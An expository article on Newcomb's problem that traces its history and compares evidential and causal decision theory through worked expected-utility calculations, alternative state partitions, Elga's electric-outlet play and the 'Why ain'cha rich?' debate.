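# Newcomb's problem and the failure of ideal rational choice

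## The problem and the ideal agent who faces it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. A person faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a being or machine with an excellent record, the Predictor, forecast the person's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. The person knows all of this except which forecast the Predictor made.

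| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column, which favours taking both boxes. But the Predictor is rarely wrong, so nearly all one-boxers get a million dollars and nearly all two-boxers get a thousand, which favours taking only one.

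### Origin

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960. Benford, who had written papers with Newcomb, reports with Wolpert in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) that Newcomb meant it as a test of his own ideas and never published it. Newcomb would have taken only one box, since he saw no sense in fighting a God-like being. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard the problem at a cocktail party in 1963 from Martin Kruskal, a Princeton scientist and a friend of Newcomb's. According to the article that Slate ran after Nozick's death in 2002, he later called it "the most consequential party I have attended".

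Nozick's 1969 paper, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", introduced the puzzle to philosophers, and Martin Gardner's mathematical games column in *Scientific American* brought it to a wider audience in July 1973. Nozick had more than 650 pages of readers' letters to read, and Gardner printed Nozick's response in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Nozick returned to the subject in a 1993 book, as Schmidtz and Wright note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*.

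In a remark that almost every later discussion repeats, Nozick wrote in 1969 that he had tried the problem on a large number of friends and students. Nearly all of them found it perfectly obvious what to do, but "these people seem to divide almost evenly on the problem", with many on each side thinking the other side silly. This was a teacher's impression, which pollsters and experimenters have since checked. The problem differs from most hard questions in that people with identical information confidently disagree. If everyone were unsure instead, one might suspect that the story left something out.

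### What the story has to hold fixed

Small changes to the story remove the conflict, so philosophers have added stipulations to rule them out. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) lists thirteen stipulations, which he regards as mostly uncontroversial, though writers often leave some unstated. Whether any real situation could satisfy them all is a separate dispute.

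The Predictor fills the boxes before the choice, and nobody can alter the contents afterwards. In Neal's version, the chooser then goes into a separate room with pencil, paper and ample time. The order matters because a person who started deliberating while the Predictor was still examining them could help to cause a forecast of one-boxing by leaning towards one box. That would give them an ordinary causal reason to lean that way. Some of Gardner's correspondents said they would try to settle on one box if the Predictor had yet to make its forecast when they began to think, but would take both if it had already finished. Nozick emphasized that the contents are already fixed by imagining a box with a transparent far side, through which somebody has been staring at the contents for a week before the chooser acts. He did not think this changed the problem significantly.

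Nothing acts backwards in time, either. The Predictor is part of the physical world and works from evidence available before the choice, such as a brain scan or a life history. If a choice could affect an earlier event, one-boxing would be a way to get the million into the box, and nobody would have a reason to argue against it. Some philosophers hold that a perfect Predictor would amount to a time machine. Wolpert and Benford answer that Nozick avoided this difficulty by requiring only highly accurate forecasts, and that Newcomb did not insist on perfection.

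The chooser also knows how accurate the Predictor is. Someone who knew nothing of its record would have no reason to treat their own choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box, and the case for one-boxing would fail. Writers disagree about how accurate the Predictor must be. Nozick wanted it to be almost certain to be right, and assumed that everybody would take both boxes if it were right 60 percent of the time. Neal thinks Nozick misjudged people, and points out that many later writers accept 90 percent accuracy.

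The record must also apply to this chooser. A Predictor that is right nine times in ten might predict badly for some unusual tenth of the population, and a person with reason to think they belonged to that tenth could disregard its record. So Neal requires that nothing the chooser knows about themselves (a home in Paris, a headache, a first inclination towards one box) changes their estimate of the Predictor's accuracy, whichever choice they make. This is the least familiar of the conditions and probably the hardest to satisfy.

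The agent plays only once and cares only about money. Someone who expected to play again might sensibly give up $1,000 today to look like a one-boxer tomorrow, and there would be no puzzle. The novelist Isaac Asimov wrote to Gardner that he would take both boxes without hesitation, to affirm free will and defy God, and would think the lost million well spent. His reason is intelligible, but it belongs to a different problem, in which defiance has a value of its own. Most treatments also assume that each extra dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last. This assumption is a convenience, because where it fails, one can adjust the sums to keep the differences in value in the same proportions.

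Nozick also added a rule that the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects a random choice, to stop people from escaping the problem by tossing a coin. Neal finds the rule unmotivated, but agrees that hardly anyone would have a reason to toss a coin in the standard problem.

The philosophers Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce use a simpler version, with no boxes. Someone offers the chooser a thousand-dollar bill, which the chooser may accept or refuse. The Predictor has already paid a million dollars into the chooser's bank account if it expected a refusal, and nothing if it expected the chooser to accept. Refusing corresponds to one-boxing and accepting to two-boxing, and the payoffs match those in the table. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) states the problem almost as simply, with the large sum in its box if and only if the Predictor expected the chooser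 to leave the small one alone. One-boxing can look like reaching for a million dollars in the original story, but with the bill it looks like turning down a thousand, because the million is already in the bank or it isn't. A one-boxer will reply that the people who turn down the thousand are the ones with the million in the bank, so the simpler version doesn't settle which choice is right. It does make people less likely to choose either option because they misunderstood the offer.

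### Acts, states and expected utility

Decision theorists describe all such choices in the same few terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces them through a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying and not studying are the *acts*, the options within the student's control. Passing and failing are the *states*, the ways the world might be that affect the result. An act and a state together make an *outcome*, such as studying and passing, which combines the benefit of passing with the effort of studying. *Utility* is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. *Credence* is the agent's degree of belief in something, expressed as a probability.

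Some invented figures show how the terms fit together. Say that passing is worth 10 units of utility to the student and that studying costs 1. The student's credence in passing is 0.9 on the supposition of studying and 0.5 on the supposition of not studying. The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(study) = 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8

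EU(don't study) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

An agent who maximises expected utility therefore studies.

In the encyclopedia entry's example, studying raises the chance of passing, so the student would be mistaken to reason, "If I am going to pass, studying is wasted effort. If I am going to fail, it is wasted effort as well. So I had better not study." The mistake is tempting because, on the figures above, not studying is better by one unit in either state.

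In Newcomb's problem the acts are one-boxing and two-boxing, the states are the two forecasts the Predictor may have made, and the outcomes are the four cells of the table. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in either state, just as idleness was better by one unit. But unlike in the student's case, the evidence an act provides differs from what it can cause, since one-boxing is excellent evidence that the million is in the box but does nothing to put it there. Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about whether the probabilities in the formula should follow the evidence or only what the act can bring about. That choice makes no difference for the student, but it is decisive in Newcomb's problem.

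### The ideal agent

Real people fall short of any theory of this kind. They value a bet more than its expected utility warrants, or they get confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person so confused about bets on a coin that their preferences fit a 60 percent probability of heads, although the tosses they have seen lead them to believe it is 40 percent. If someone like that got only $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, the result would not count against the theory of rational choice.

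Philosophers therefore imagine an *ideal agent*. Its preferences are coherent, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Its credences obey the laws of probability. It has no limits on memory or reasoning, and it always performs the act that its decision theory recommends. These assumptions rule out errors caused by bad arithmetic, forgetfulness or weakness of will. An ideal agent does not forget the Predictor's record while deliberating, and if it concludes that it should take both boxes, it takes both.

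The ideal agent knows no more about the contents of the opaque box than anyone else in its position. It has desires, which the theory takes as given. The Predictor can study its past and psychology, and may well find it easier to predict than an ordinary person, because its choice follows from its theory without interference from moods or mistakes. The agent cannot change the rules of the game. Some writers also assume that it knows its own beliefs and desires completely, but this extra assumption has large consequences.

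The definition also doesn't specify which theory the agent follows. An ideal follower of causal decision theory and an ideal follower of evidential decision theory are both flawless by the standards of their own theories, yet they may choose differently when faced with the two boxes. Idealising the agent removes the usual excuses, so when an ideal agent does badly, the fault lies with the principle it followed or with the situation it was in. Much of the literature on Newcomb's problem is a dispute about which of these is at fault.

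Neal shows that the other players cannot all be ideal. Perfectly rational players would all make the same choice, whichever choice is rational, and the Predictor would need no skill to predict it. So the ideal agent has to play alongside ordinary people, and it can see how they fare.

Neal quotes a game-show scene by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) in which both kinds of chooser play. An oracle with a 99 percent record has interviewed both contestants. The first, a single working parent of three, says that she needs the money and that most people who pick one box win the million. She picks one box and wins the million, while the philosophy students in the audience scoff. The second, a graduate student in philosophy, reasons that the million is either in the box or not, that she cannot change this now, and that there is no point in giving up the other $1,000. She takes both boxes, finds the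 opaque one empty, and leaves muttering that she would have had nothing if she had taken only that box.

Neal objects that this is not strictly Newcomb's problem. The oracle had asked the student only whether she studied philosophy. Since she knew how philosophy students choose, she could have worked out in advance that the box was empty. The objection no longer applies if she is a newcomer who has never heard her fellow students' opinions and has no reason to think she is unusual among them. She can still reason as she did, and the oracle will almost certainly still have left the box empty.

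Two-boxers like the student fully expect to leave with $1,000 and think taking both boxes is the best choice regardless. Many of Gardner's correspondents thought two-boxers were trying to fool the Predictor, and Nozick corrected them. Several two-boxers had written to lament that rational people would do worse than irrational ones, but they didn't change their minds. Suppose an ideal agent takes the student's place, reasons as she did, and makes no errors. It too can expect to leave with $1,000, while the parent, who merely noticed which box makes people rich and took it, has $1 million.

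## How two accepted principles give opposite answers

In the game-show scene, the philosophy student relied on the principle of dominance, while the working parent picked the act with the higher expected utility. Both principles work well in ordinary decisions and usually lead to the same choice.

### Dominance and expected utility in ordinary decisions

One act *dominates* another if it has the better outcome in every possible state of the world. The dominance principle is that an agent should prefer the act that dominates. Suppose two bookmakers take the same $20 bet on a match, but one pays $5 more if the bet wins and refunds $5 more if it loses. A gambler can choose that one without any opinion about the match, and it is hard to fault that reasoning.

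Few choices are so easy. Titelbaum, in a textbook chapter on decision theory, considers somebody who is wondering whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it has a utility of 0 in rain and −1 on a dry day, when it is a nuisance. Leaving it at home has a utility of −10 in rain and 0 on a dry day. Neither act dominates, so the person has to consider how likely rain is. With a credence of 0.3 in rain, the sums are:

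EU(take it) = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7

EU(leave it) = 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3

An umbrella is worth carrying even on a day that will probably be dry, because getting soaked is much worse than carrying it unnecessarily. The dominance principle does not account for how much worse one outcome is than another.

The statistician Leonard Savage set out this method in 1954. In his framework credences attach to the states alone, which are the columns of a decision table:

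EU(A) = Σ Cr(S) × u(A & S)

A is an act, S is a state of the world, Cr(S) is the agent's credence that S holds, and u(A & S) is the utility of doing A when S holds. Σ means adding up the products for all the states, which must exclude one another and cover every possibility.

The two principles cannot conflict under this formula. Each state has the same weight whichever act the agent is considering, so an act that does better in every state must also have the higher average. This result depends on using the same weights for every act, which is reasonable for the weather because it will be the same with or without the umbrella.

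### When dominance misleads

Relying on dominance is not reasonable for the exam student, who is more likely to pass after studying. Titelbaum takes a more serious example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A country is deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, and it knows that its rival will make the same choice. War has a utility of −100 if both are armed and −50 if neither is. Peace has a utility of 0 with the weapons and 50 without them. Disarming is better by 50 units in both war and peace, so it dominates. Yet a believer in deterrence might put the probability of war at 0.1 if the country arms and 0.8 if it disarms. On those figures, arming has an expected utility of −10 and disarming −30. The figures may well be doubted, but someone who accepts them should not rely on dominance.

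Savage knew of the difficulty and required the states to be independent of the acts. An agent can often meet this requirement by describing the states more carefully. Instead of "pass" and "fail", the exam student could use the states "I would pass whether or not I studied", "I would pass only if I studied" and "I would fail whether or not I studied". Credences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in these states give the same chances of passing as before, 0.9 with study and 0.5 without. Not studying no longer dominates, because studying is better in the second state. The expected utilities are again 8 for studying and 5 for not studying.

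Jeffrey doubted that agents could always find independent states. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965) he let the weights vary with the act:

EU(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × u(A & S)

The one new symbol, Cr(S | A), is the agent's credence in S conditional on A, which equals the credence that A and S are both true divided by the credence that A is true. In practice, it is how confident the agent would be of S on learning only that A was true. If learning A would not change the agent's credence in any of the states, Jeffrey's formula gives the same results as Savage's, and dominance reasoning is reliable. If learning A would change those credences, as in the deterrence case, Jeffrey's formula still gives a sensible answer, so before Newcomb's problem it looked like a plain improvement on Savage's.

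### Two calculations for the boxes

With a Predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, Jeffrey's formula gives:

EU(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

EU(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

Schmidtz and Wright reach these figures. They read "90 percent" as the probability of a forecast given the choice, though some critics object that the story doesn't supply that probability.

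The Predictor need not be nearly so good. If x is its accuracy, one-boxing has the higher expected utility when:

1,000,000x > 1,001,000(1 − x) + 1,000x

2,000,000x > 1,001,000

x > 0.5005

The evidential calculation favours taking one box as soon as the Predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time, which is barely better than chance. The threshold is this low because the million is a thousand times the sum in the visible box. Even at Nozick's 60 percent, one-boxing has an expected value of $600,000, compared with $401,000 for two-boxing. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner calculated the same threshold and saw no problem.

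A two-boxer does the sum differently. The million is in the opaque box or it isn't, and the agent has some credence p that it is. Since nothing the agent does now can alter the contents, the two-boxer gives p the same value in both lines:

EU(one box) = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p

EU(two boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out exactly $1,000 ahead, whatever probability p the agent assigns to the million being there. The agent should therefore take both boxes whether they think the million is almost certainly there or almost certainly not. The Predictor's accuracy affects p, and so how much money the agent expects to get, but it doesn't change the $1,000 difference.

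For an agent who is almost sure of taking both boxes and trusts a 90 percent Predictor, the two calculations differ mainly in the value they give one-boxing. This agent's credence that the million is there must be close to 0.1, so both calculations value two-boxing at about $101,000. One-boxing, the act the agent is about to reject, is worth $900,000 on the evidential calculation and about $100,000 on the causal one. The evidential figure is what the agent would expect to get on learning that they had one-boxed, while the causal figure is what they would expect to get by leaving the thousand dollars behind, given that they already think the opaque box is probably empty.

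William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, was one of the few two-boxers who tried to explain the one-boxers' mistake. He said that they compare the average winnings of two groups of people, when they should compare what one person would get from each choice. Nozick thought this only restated the difficulty, since the dispute is about which probabilities that person should use.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives another argument for the causal calculation, one that goes back to Nozick. In its version, the agent has a friend who helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would be better. If the opaque box is empty, the friend will signal "take both", so that the agent gets at least the thousand. If it holds the million, the friend will still signal "take both", so that the agent gets the extra thousand. The agent knows the advice in advance,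 and can follow it without looking at the signal or even having such a friend. People usually rely on probabilities when they don't know what a better-informed adviser would recommend. Here the agent does know, so it would be odd to let probabilities override the advice. A one-boxer can answer that an agent who makes a habit of taking this advice will nearly always find the opaque box empty. The textbook finds no consensus after more than fifty years of debate.

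### Two ways of dividing the states

The story itself doesn't settle how to draw the table. Section one used the Predictor's two possible forecasts as the states, and in that table two-boxing dominates. One can also divide the possibilities by whether the Predictor is right:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

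The acts and the four sums of money are the same as before, but neither act dominates now, because one-boxing is far better if the Predictor is right and two-boxing is far better if it is wrong. Using this table therefore requires the probabilities of its columns. With 0.9 for "right" and 0.1 for "wrong", even Savage's formula gives an expected $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

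Savage's formula therefore supports either answer, depending on how the agent divides the states. Requiring the states to be independent of the acts was meant to prevent this, but it is not clear which kind of independence the agent should require. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes three kinds. States and acts are *logically* independent if every combination of them is possible. This is too weak to help, since it is possible to study and fail. A state is *probabilistically* independent of an act if learning that the agent performed the act would not change one's credence in the state. It is *causally* independent if the act has no influence on whether the state holds.

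In Newcomb's problem, requiring probabilistic independence leads to a different table than requiring causal independence. Whether the Predictor is right is probabilistically independent of the choice, because the agent trusts the Predictor equally either way. The contents of the box are not, because the agent's credence that the million is there is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. Causally, the choice has no influence on the contents, but it helps determine whether the Predictor was right. If the forecast was "one box", the agent makes the Predictor wrong by taking both.

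Nozick noticed in 1969 that the probability that the million is there and the probability that the Predictor is right can both stay the same across the two acts only if each is one half. Suppose an agent's credence that the million is there is p whichever act they consider. If they one-box, the Predictor is right exactly when it put the million there, so their credence that it is right is p. If they two-box, that credence is 1 − p. The two are equal only when p is one half. In any other case, the agent has to decide which facts to hold fixed while comparing the acts, and that decision largely settles which choice looks better.

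According to the textbook, evidential decision theory requires states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, and causal decision theory requires states that are causally independent of them. Followers of either theory can use Savage's formula once they have chosen states that meet its requirement. Each camp then accuses the other of repeating the exam student's mistake. One-boxers say the forecast table omits how the probability of the million varies with the choice, while two-boxers say the right-or-wrong table omits that the million is already in the box or not.

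In his 1969 paper, Nozick considered a compromise rule that applies dominance if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts and otherwise maximises expected utility with conditional probabilities. This rule handles the exam and the deterrence case correctly, and it favours taking one box, since the contents are not probabilistically independent of the choice. Many of Gardner's correspondents later proposed the same rule, but Nozick had already rejected it because of cases such as a man who avoids an academic career only because a leaning towards it would be a sign of an inherited disease.

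In its place Nozick proposed that dominance applies whenever the acts do not influence which state obtains, even if they are strong evidence about it. The exam student still should not use dominance, because studying influences the result. Someone facing the two boxes should use it and take both, though by 1993 Nozick preferred to give some weight to each way of reasoning. The 1969 proposal implied that Savage and Jeffrey were both partly wrong. Savage's principles permitted dominance reasoning even where acts influence the states, unless the agent had chosen the states with care, and Jeffrey's formula let evidence override dominance even where acts had no influence. Nozick admitted in a footnote that he had not explained words like "influence" and that a precise account would be difficult.

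### The formula of evidential decision theory

Jeffrey's theory now goes by the name of evidential decision theory (EDT), and its defenders keep his formula unchanged:

V(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × u(A & S)

The letter V, for *value*, comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who wanted to distinguish this quantity from a causal one. V measures how welcome the news of A would be. Titelbaum points out that the same calculation works for events a person can't control. A sports fan can work out whether hearing that an injured favourite will play tonight would be good news by weighing the pleasure of seeing him against the chance that his injury hasn't healed. An agent who follows EDT evaluates their own acts in this way and performs the one they would be happiest to learn of. For the boxes, Cr(million | one box) is 0.9 and Cr(million | two boxes) is 0.1, so V is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000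 for two-boxing.

EDT has attractions besides the million its followers can expect to win in Newcomb's problem. It relies on conditional credence, which probability theory defines exactly, and not on causation, which philosophers have argued about for centuries and some have wanted to eliminate. EDT also fits a natural idea of desire. On Jeffrey's theory, V(A) is how desirable the agent finds it that A is true, so an agent who follows EDT always picks an option at least as desirable as any other. Causal decision theorists must accept that a rational agent will sometimes knowingly pass over the more desirable option.

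### Causal decision theory with counterfactuals

Robert Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, which he wrote in May 1972 just after discovering Nozick's paper, proposed the change that produced causal decision theory (CDT). He saw only one rational choice, the dominating one, and wanted a version of expected utility that agreed with it. Deliberating, he argued, means comparing what will happen if one does something with what would happen if one did something else. An act may be a sign of a desirable state without helping to bring it about, and "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for the act. He therefore replaced the conditional credence with the credence in a conditional sentence, "if I were to do A, then S would be the case". Gibbard and Harper developed the idea and made it public in 1978:

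U(A) = Σ Cr(A □→ S) × u(A & S)

A □→ S means "if A were the case, S would be the case", so Cr(A □→ S) is the agent's credence that S would hold if they did A. Such sentences are called *counterfactuals*, or subjunctive conditionals. U, for *utility*, measures how well the act would serve the agent's aims.

An example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how this differs from conditional credence. Suppose that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If one adds this to one's other beliefs, including that Hitler never used such weapons, one concludes that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. If one asks instead what would have happened had Germany acquired them, the likely answer is that Hitler would have used them. The first line of reasoning revises beliefs about the past to fit the supposition, as conditional credence does. The second keeps the past fixed as far as possible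 and infers what would have followed.

Both kinds of reasoning apply to the boxes, and the conditionals behind them can both be true of the same person. *Decision and Tenable Conditionals* (Fusco, 2024) quotes the philosopher David Lewis's diagnosis that one-boxers are convinced by "if I take one box I will be a millionaire". Lewis and other two-boxers were convinced by a counterfactual, that if they took only one box they would be a thousand dollars poorer than if they took both.

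In Gibbard and Harper's formula, the agent's credence that the million would be there if they took one box equals their credence that it is there, because taking one box doesn't move it. The same is true of taking both, so Cr(one box □→ million) and Cr(two boxes □→ million) both equal p. The formula therefore gives the causal calculation above, with $1,000,000p for one box and $1,000,000p + $1,000 for both. Stalnaker added that after taking both boxes, it would be rational for him to bet that the opaque one is empty, while if he had taken one box, it would have been rational to bet on the million. He saw no reason to regret taking both, since a different choice could have changed only the fair odds on the bet and not what was in the box.

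The formula's answer depends on how its counterfactuals are read. People sometimes reason back from an act to its past, as in "If I were to take one box, the Predictor would have foreseen it." An agent who reads the formula that way gets the evidential answer. Dorst argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that philosophers attracted to Gibbard and Harper's approach must either accept a theory much closer to EDT than it first appears, or stop explaining CDT through counterfactuals. Most causal decision theorists reply by specifying which counterfactuals they mean. Brian Skyrms, for example, stipulated that everything outside the agent's influence stays as it is.

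Chance raises a separate difficulty. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* illustrates it with a terrible bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Perhaps there is no fact about how a coin would land if nobody tosses it, so neither "you would lose $99" nor "you would lose $100" is true. An agent who is sure of this has zero credence in each, so the expected utility of the bet is zero and buying it seems no worse than walking away.

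### Causal decision theory with dependency hypotheses

Lewis published a more general version in 1981 that avoids this trouble. Its states are *dependency hypotheses*. Each of these is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on what the agent does now:

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × V(A & K)

K is a dependency hypothesis, Cr(K) is the agent's credence in it, and V(A & K) is the value of doing A if it is true. This is the same V as in Jeffrey's theory, but it causes no problem within a single hypothesis, because the hypothesis already specifies what the act can bring about. If chance is involved, a hypothesis can give the chances of each act's possible outcomes. For example, buying the bet might give an even chance of losing $99 or $100. The exam student's improved states, such as "I would pass only if I studied", were simple dependency hypotheses.

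Only two hypotheses fit Newcomb's problem: either the million is in the box whatever the agent does, or it is absent whatever the agent does. If the agent has credence p in the first and 1 − p in the second, Lewis's formula gives the same result as Gibbard and Harper's, with two-boxing worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. Gallow proves that the two versions always agree if there is a fact about which outcome each act would have and the outcomes include everything the agent cares about. Lewis's formula still works when, because of chance, there is no fact about which outcome an act would have.

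Lewis's version also shows how sure the agent has to be that the choice has no influence. Suppose the agent has a small credence q in a third hypothesis, that the million is there if they take one box and absent if they take both, because of some trick or some unknown physics. Keeping p for the hypothesis that the million is there regardless, the sums become:

U(one box) = $1,000,000(p + q)

U(two boxes) = $1,000,000p + $1,000

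One-boxing is better if q is greater than 0.001. A follower of CDT who thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that the choice controls the contents should therefore take one box, for purely causal reasons. Schmidtz and Wright reach much the same view without the formula. They would take both boxes if they knew their choice had no effect on the contents, but only the opaque one if they couldn't rule such an effect out. Some people who take one box may be acting on a doubt of this kind, and if so, they don't disagree with CDT. An ideal agent who accepts the story as told has no such doubt, so it takes both boxes if it follows CDT.

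## Why an agent who reasons from causes ends up poorer

A follower of CDT can at least expect to gain $1,000 from the boxes. *Newcomb University* (Elga, 2020), a short play, keeps the reasoning but replaces the money with electric shocks.

### The professor and the outlets

In the first scene Professor Causey, an expert on causal decision theory, shows Ms Neutra, a possible donor, around a research building. Whenever they come to an electrical outlet, he sticks his finger in it and gets a painful shock. Neutra and the other passers-by leave the outlets alone and come to no harm. Causey expects this pattern to continue. When Neutra asks why he does it, he says he is trying to reduce the number of shocks he gets.

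The outlets turn out to contain brain scanners. When someone approaches, the outlet predicts whether that person will touch it and irrevocably selects one of two programs. Program A, for people predicted to touch the outlet, gives an ordinary shock to anyone who touches it and a slightly worse shock, from a distance, to anyone who doesn't. Program B, for people predicted not to touch it, never shocks anyone, but plays a pleasant melody for anyone who touches the outlet.

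| | Program A (outlet expected a touch) | Program B (outlet expected no touch) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't touch | Worse shock | Nothing |
| Touch | Regular shock | Pleasant melody |

Touching has the better outcome in both columns, so Causey touches every outlet he passes. The scanners are so accurate that, to his knowledge, nobody has ever heard the melody or felt the worse shock. The building's cats rarely touch the outlets, and a cat that touches one avoids them afterwards. Most first-year students keep their fingers out even after learning how the outlets work. Causey calls them irrational and jokes that they haven't taken his advanced course yet. Neutra remarks that children, animals and first-years are safe, and that only the experts in avoiding shocks get shocked.

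Causey understands ordinary outlets. He had also been touching the outlets one floor up, but he stopped when he learned that they had no scanners.

Touching corresponds to two-boxing and walking past to one-boxing. Some invented utilities make the match exact: −11 for the worse shock, −10 for the regular one, 0 for nothing and 1 for the melody. Touching is then better by 1 unit in each column, just as two-boxing is better by $1,000. The second column is better than the first by 11 units whatever the person does, just as a forecast of one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 to either kind of chooser. If the scanner is right 90 percent of the time, the evidential values are:

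V(touch) = 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 1 = −8.9

V(don't touch) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−11) = −1.1

On the causal calculation, with credence p that program A is running, they are:

U(touch) = −10p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 11p

U(don't touch) = −11p

Touching yields one more unit for every value of p. Anyone who takes both boxes but thinks Causey is a fool therefore needs to explain why they judge the two cases differently.

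One reply Elga lists for causal theorists is that Causey looks odd because readers don't really believe in the scanners. The outlets look ordinary, so Causey seems to be acting like someone who pokes an ordinary outlet. An opponent can answer that poking an ordinary outlet is silly because people who do it usually get shocks and people who refrain usually don't, which is just as true of Causey's outlets. Elga doesn't offer the scene as a refutation of CDT, and the play's second scene makes a follower of EDT look equally odd.

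### From a better average to a rational choice

Neutra's remark is a version of a taunt that one-boxers have long aimed at two-boxers: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Price and Ahmed (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, call it the best-known argument for EDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reproduces their version of it, which has four steps:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
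2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. CDT therefore commits anyone who faces Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Price and Ahmed conclude that taking one box is the rational choice.

The first step of the argument follows from the description of the problem, so it needs no experiment. With a 90 percent Predictor, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000. The argument uses averages because luck can distort a single round, and one two-boxer in ten leaves with $1,001,000. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer called Erica and a two-boxer called Chloe, Erica explains why the long run should matter to somebody who chooses only once. She says that if a choice is rational once, it is rational every time the same choice comes up. As the rounds accumulate, a player's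 average almost certainly approaches the expected figure, so imagining many rounds largely removes the effect of luck.

Two-boxers can accept the first three steps, but the word "worse" in the fourth is ambiguous. Two-boxers end up with less on average than one-boxers, but a given two-boxer would not have got more by leaving the visible $1,000 behind. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise linking how well people who make a choice do on average to whether the choice is rational.

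Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), points out that the argument can't just assume that a choice is rational if and only if it maximises expected return. "Expected return" here means V, and causal theorists deny that rational agents maximise V. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT get richer than followers of CDT, and this needs explaining. One-boxers explain it by saying that following EDT is rational and following CDT isn't, so causal theorists need a better explanation.

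### Rewards for predicted irrationality

Gibbard and Harper (1978) argued in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* that if somebody is very good at predicting behaviour and "rewards predicted irrationality richly", then irrational people will do well. On their account, the two-boxer reasons soundly and ends up poorer because of the Predictor's policy.

Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), arguing that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because there was no million to be had when they chose. He preferred to say that the Predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, to avoid implying that the irrational choice caused the payment.

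Lewis then asked whether a one-boxer ought also to accept Gibbard and Harper's moral that a powerful enough Predictor could arrange for irrational people to get rich. He found, to his regret, that a one-boxer can consistently deny it, even though it sounds neutral about what rationality is. To prove this, he imagined the Predictor instead announcing that it will leave the million only for people it expects to make whichever choice is irrational according to EDT.

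All three possibilities lead to a contradiction. If the irrational choice is one-boxing, one-boxers almost always find the million and two-boxers almost never do, so EDT recommends one-boxing after all. If it is two-boxing, two-boxers find the million, so EDT recommends two-boxing. If EDT ranks the two choices equally, neither is irrational and the Predictor never leaves a million. But then two-boxing is better by the visible $1,000, so the choices don't tie.

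The Predictor fails because announcing a large enough reward for an act makes it rational by EDT's standard. A follower of EDT can still lose out through bad luck or surprise, but can't knowingly choose an act that goes with poverty when another goes with riches. Lewis and his fellow two-boxers did that, and he admitted that they weren't surprised to end up poor. He called the dispute a standoff. Gibbard and Harper's moral explains the two-boxers' poverty only to someone who already believes that two-boxing is rational.

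### Opportunities that two-boxers never had

James Joyce developed Lewis's remark about choice into a fuller defence in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes the central passage. Joyce uses the version of the problem with a bank account instead of boxes. Irene, who refused the thousand dollars and is rich, asks Rachel, who is not, why she took it. Rachel replies that she is not the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse. She knew this and knew that the psychologist knew it, so she had good reason to think there was no million in her account. She took the thousand dollars because it was the most she could get.

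Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were the type who refuses. Rachel admits that she does but denies that this concedes anything, because she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice." Causey could say the same about the outlets. By the time he reaches for one, program A is almost certainly running and every outcome open to him involves a shock, so he picks the milder one. Causal theorists readily agree that he would benefit from becoming a different sort of person before the next scan, but that is a separate decision from which outlet to choose now.

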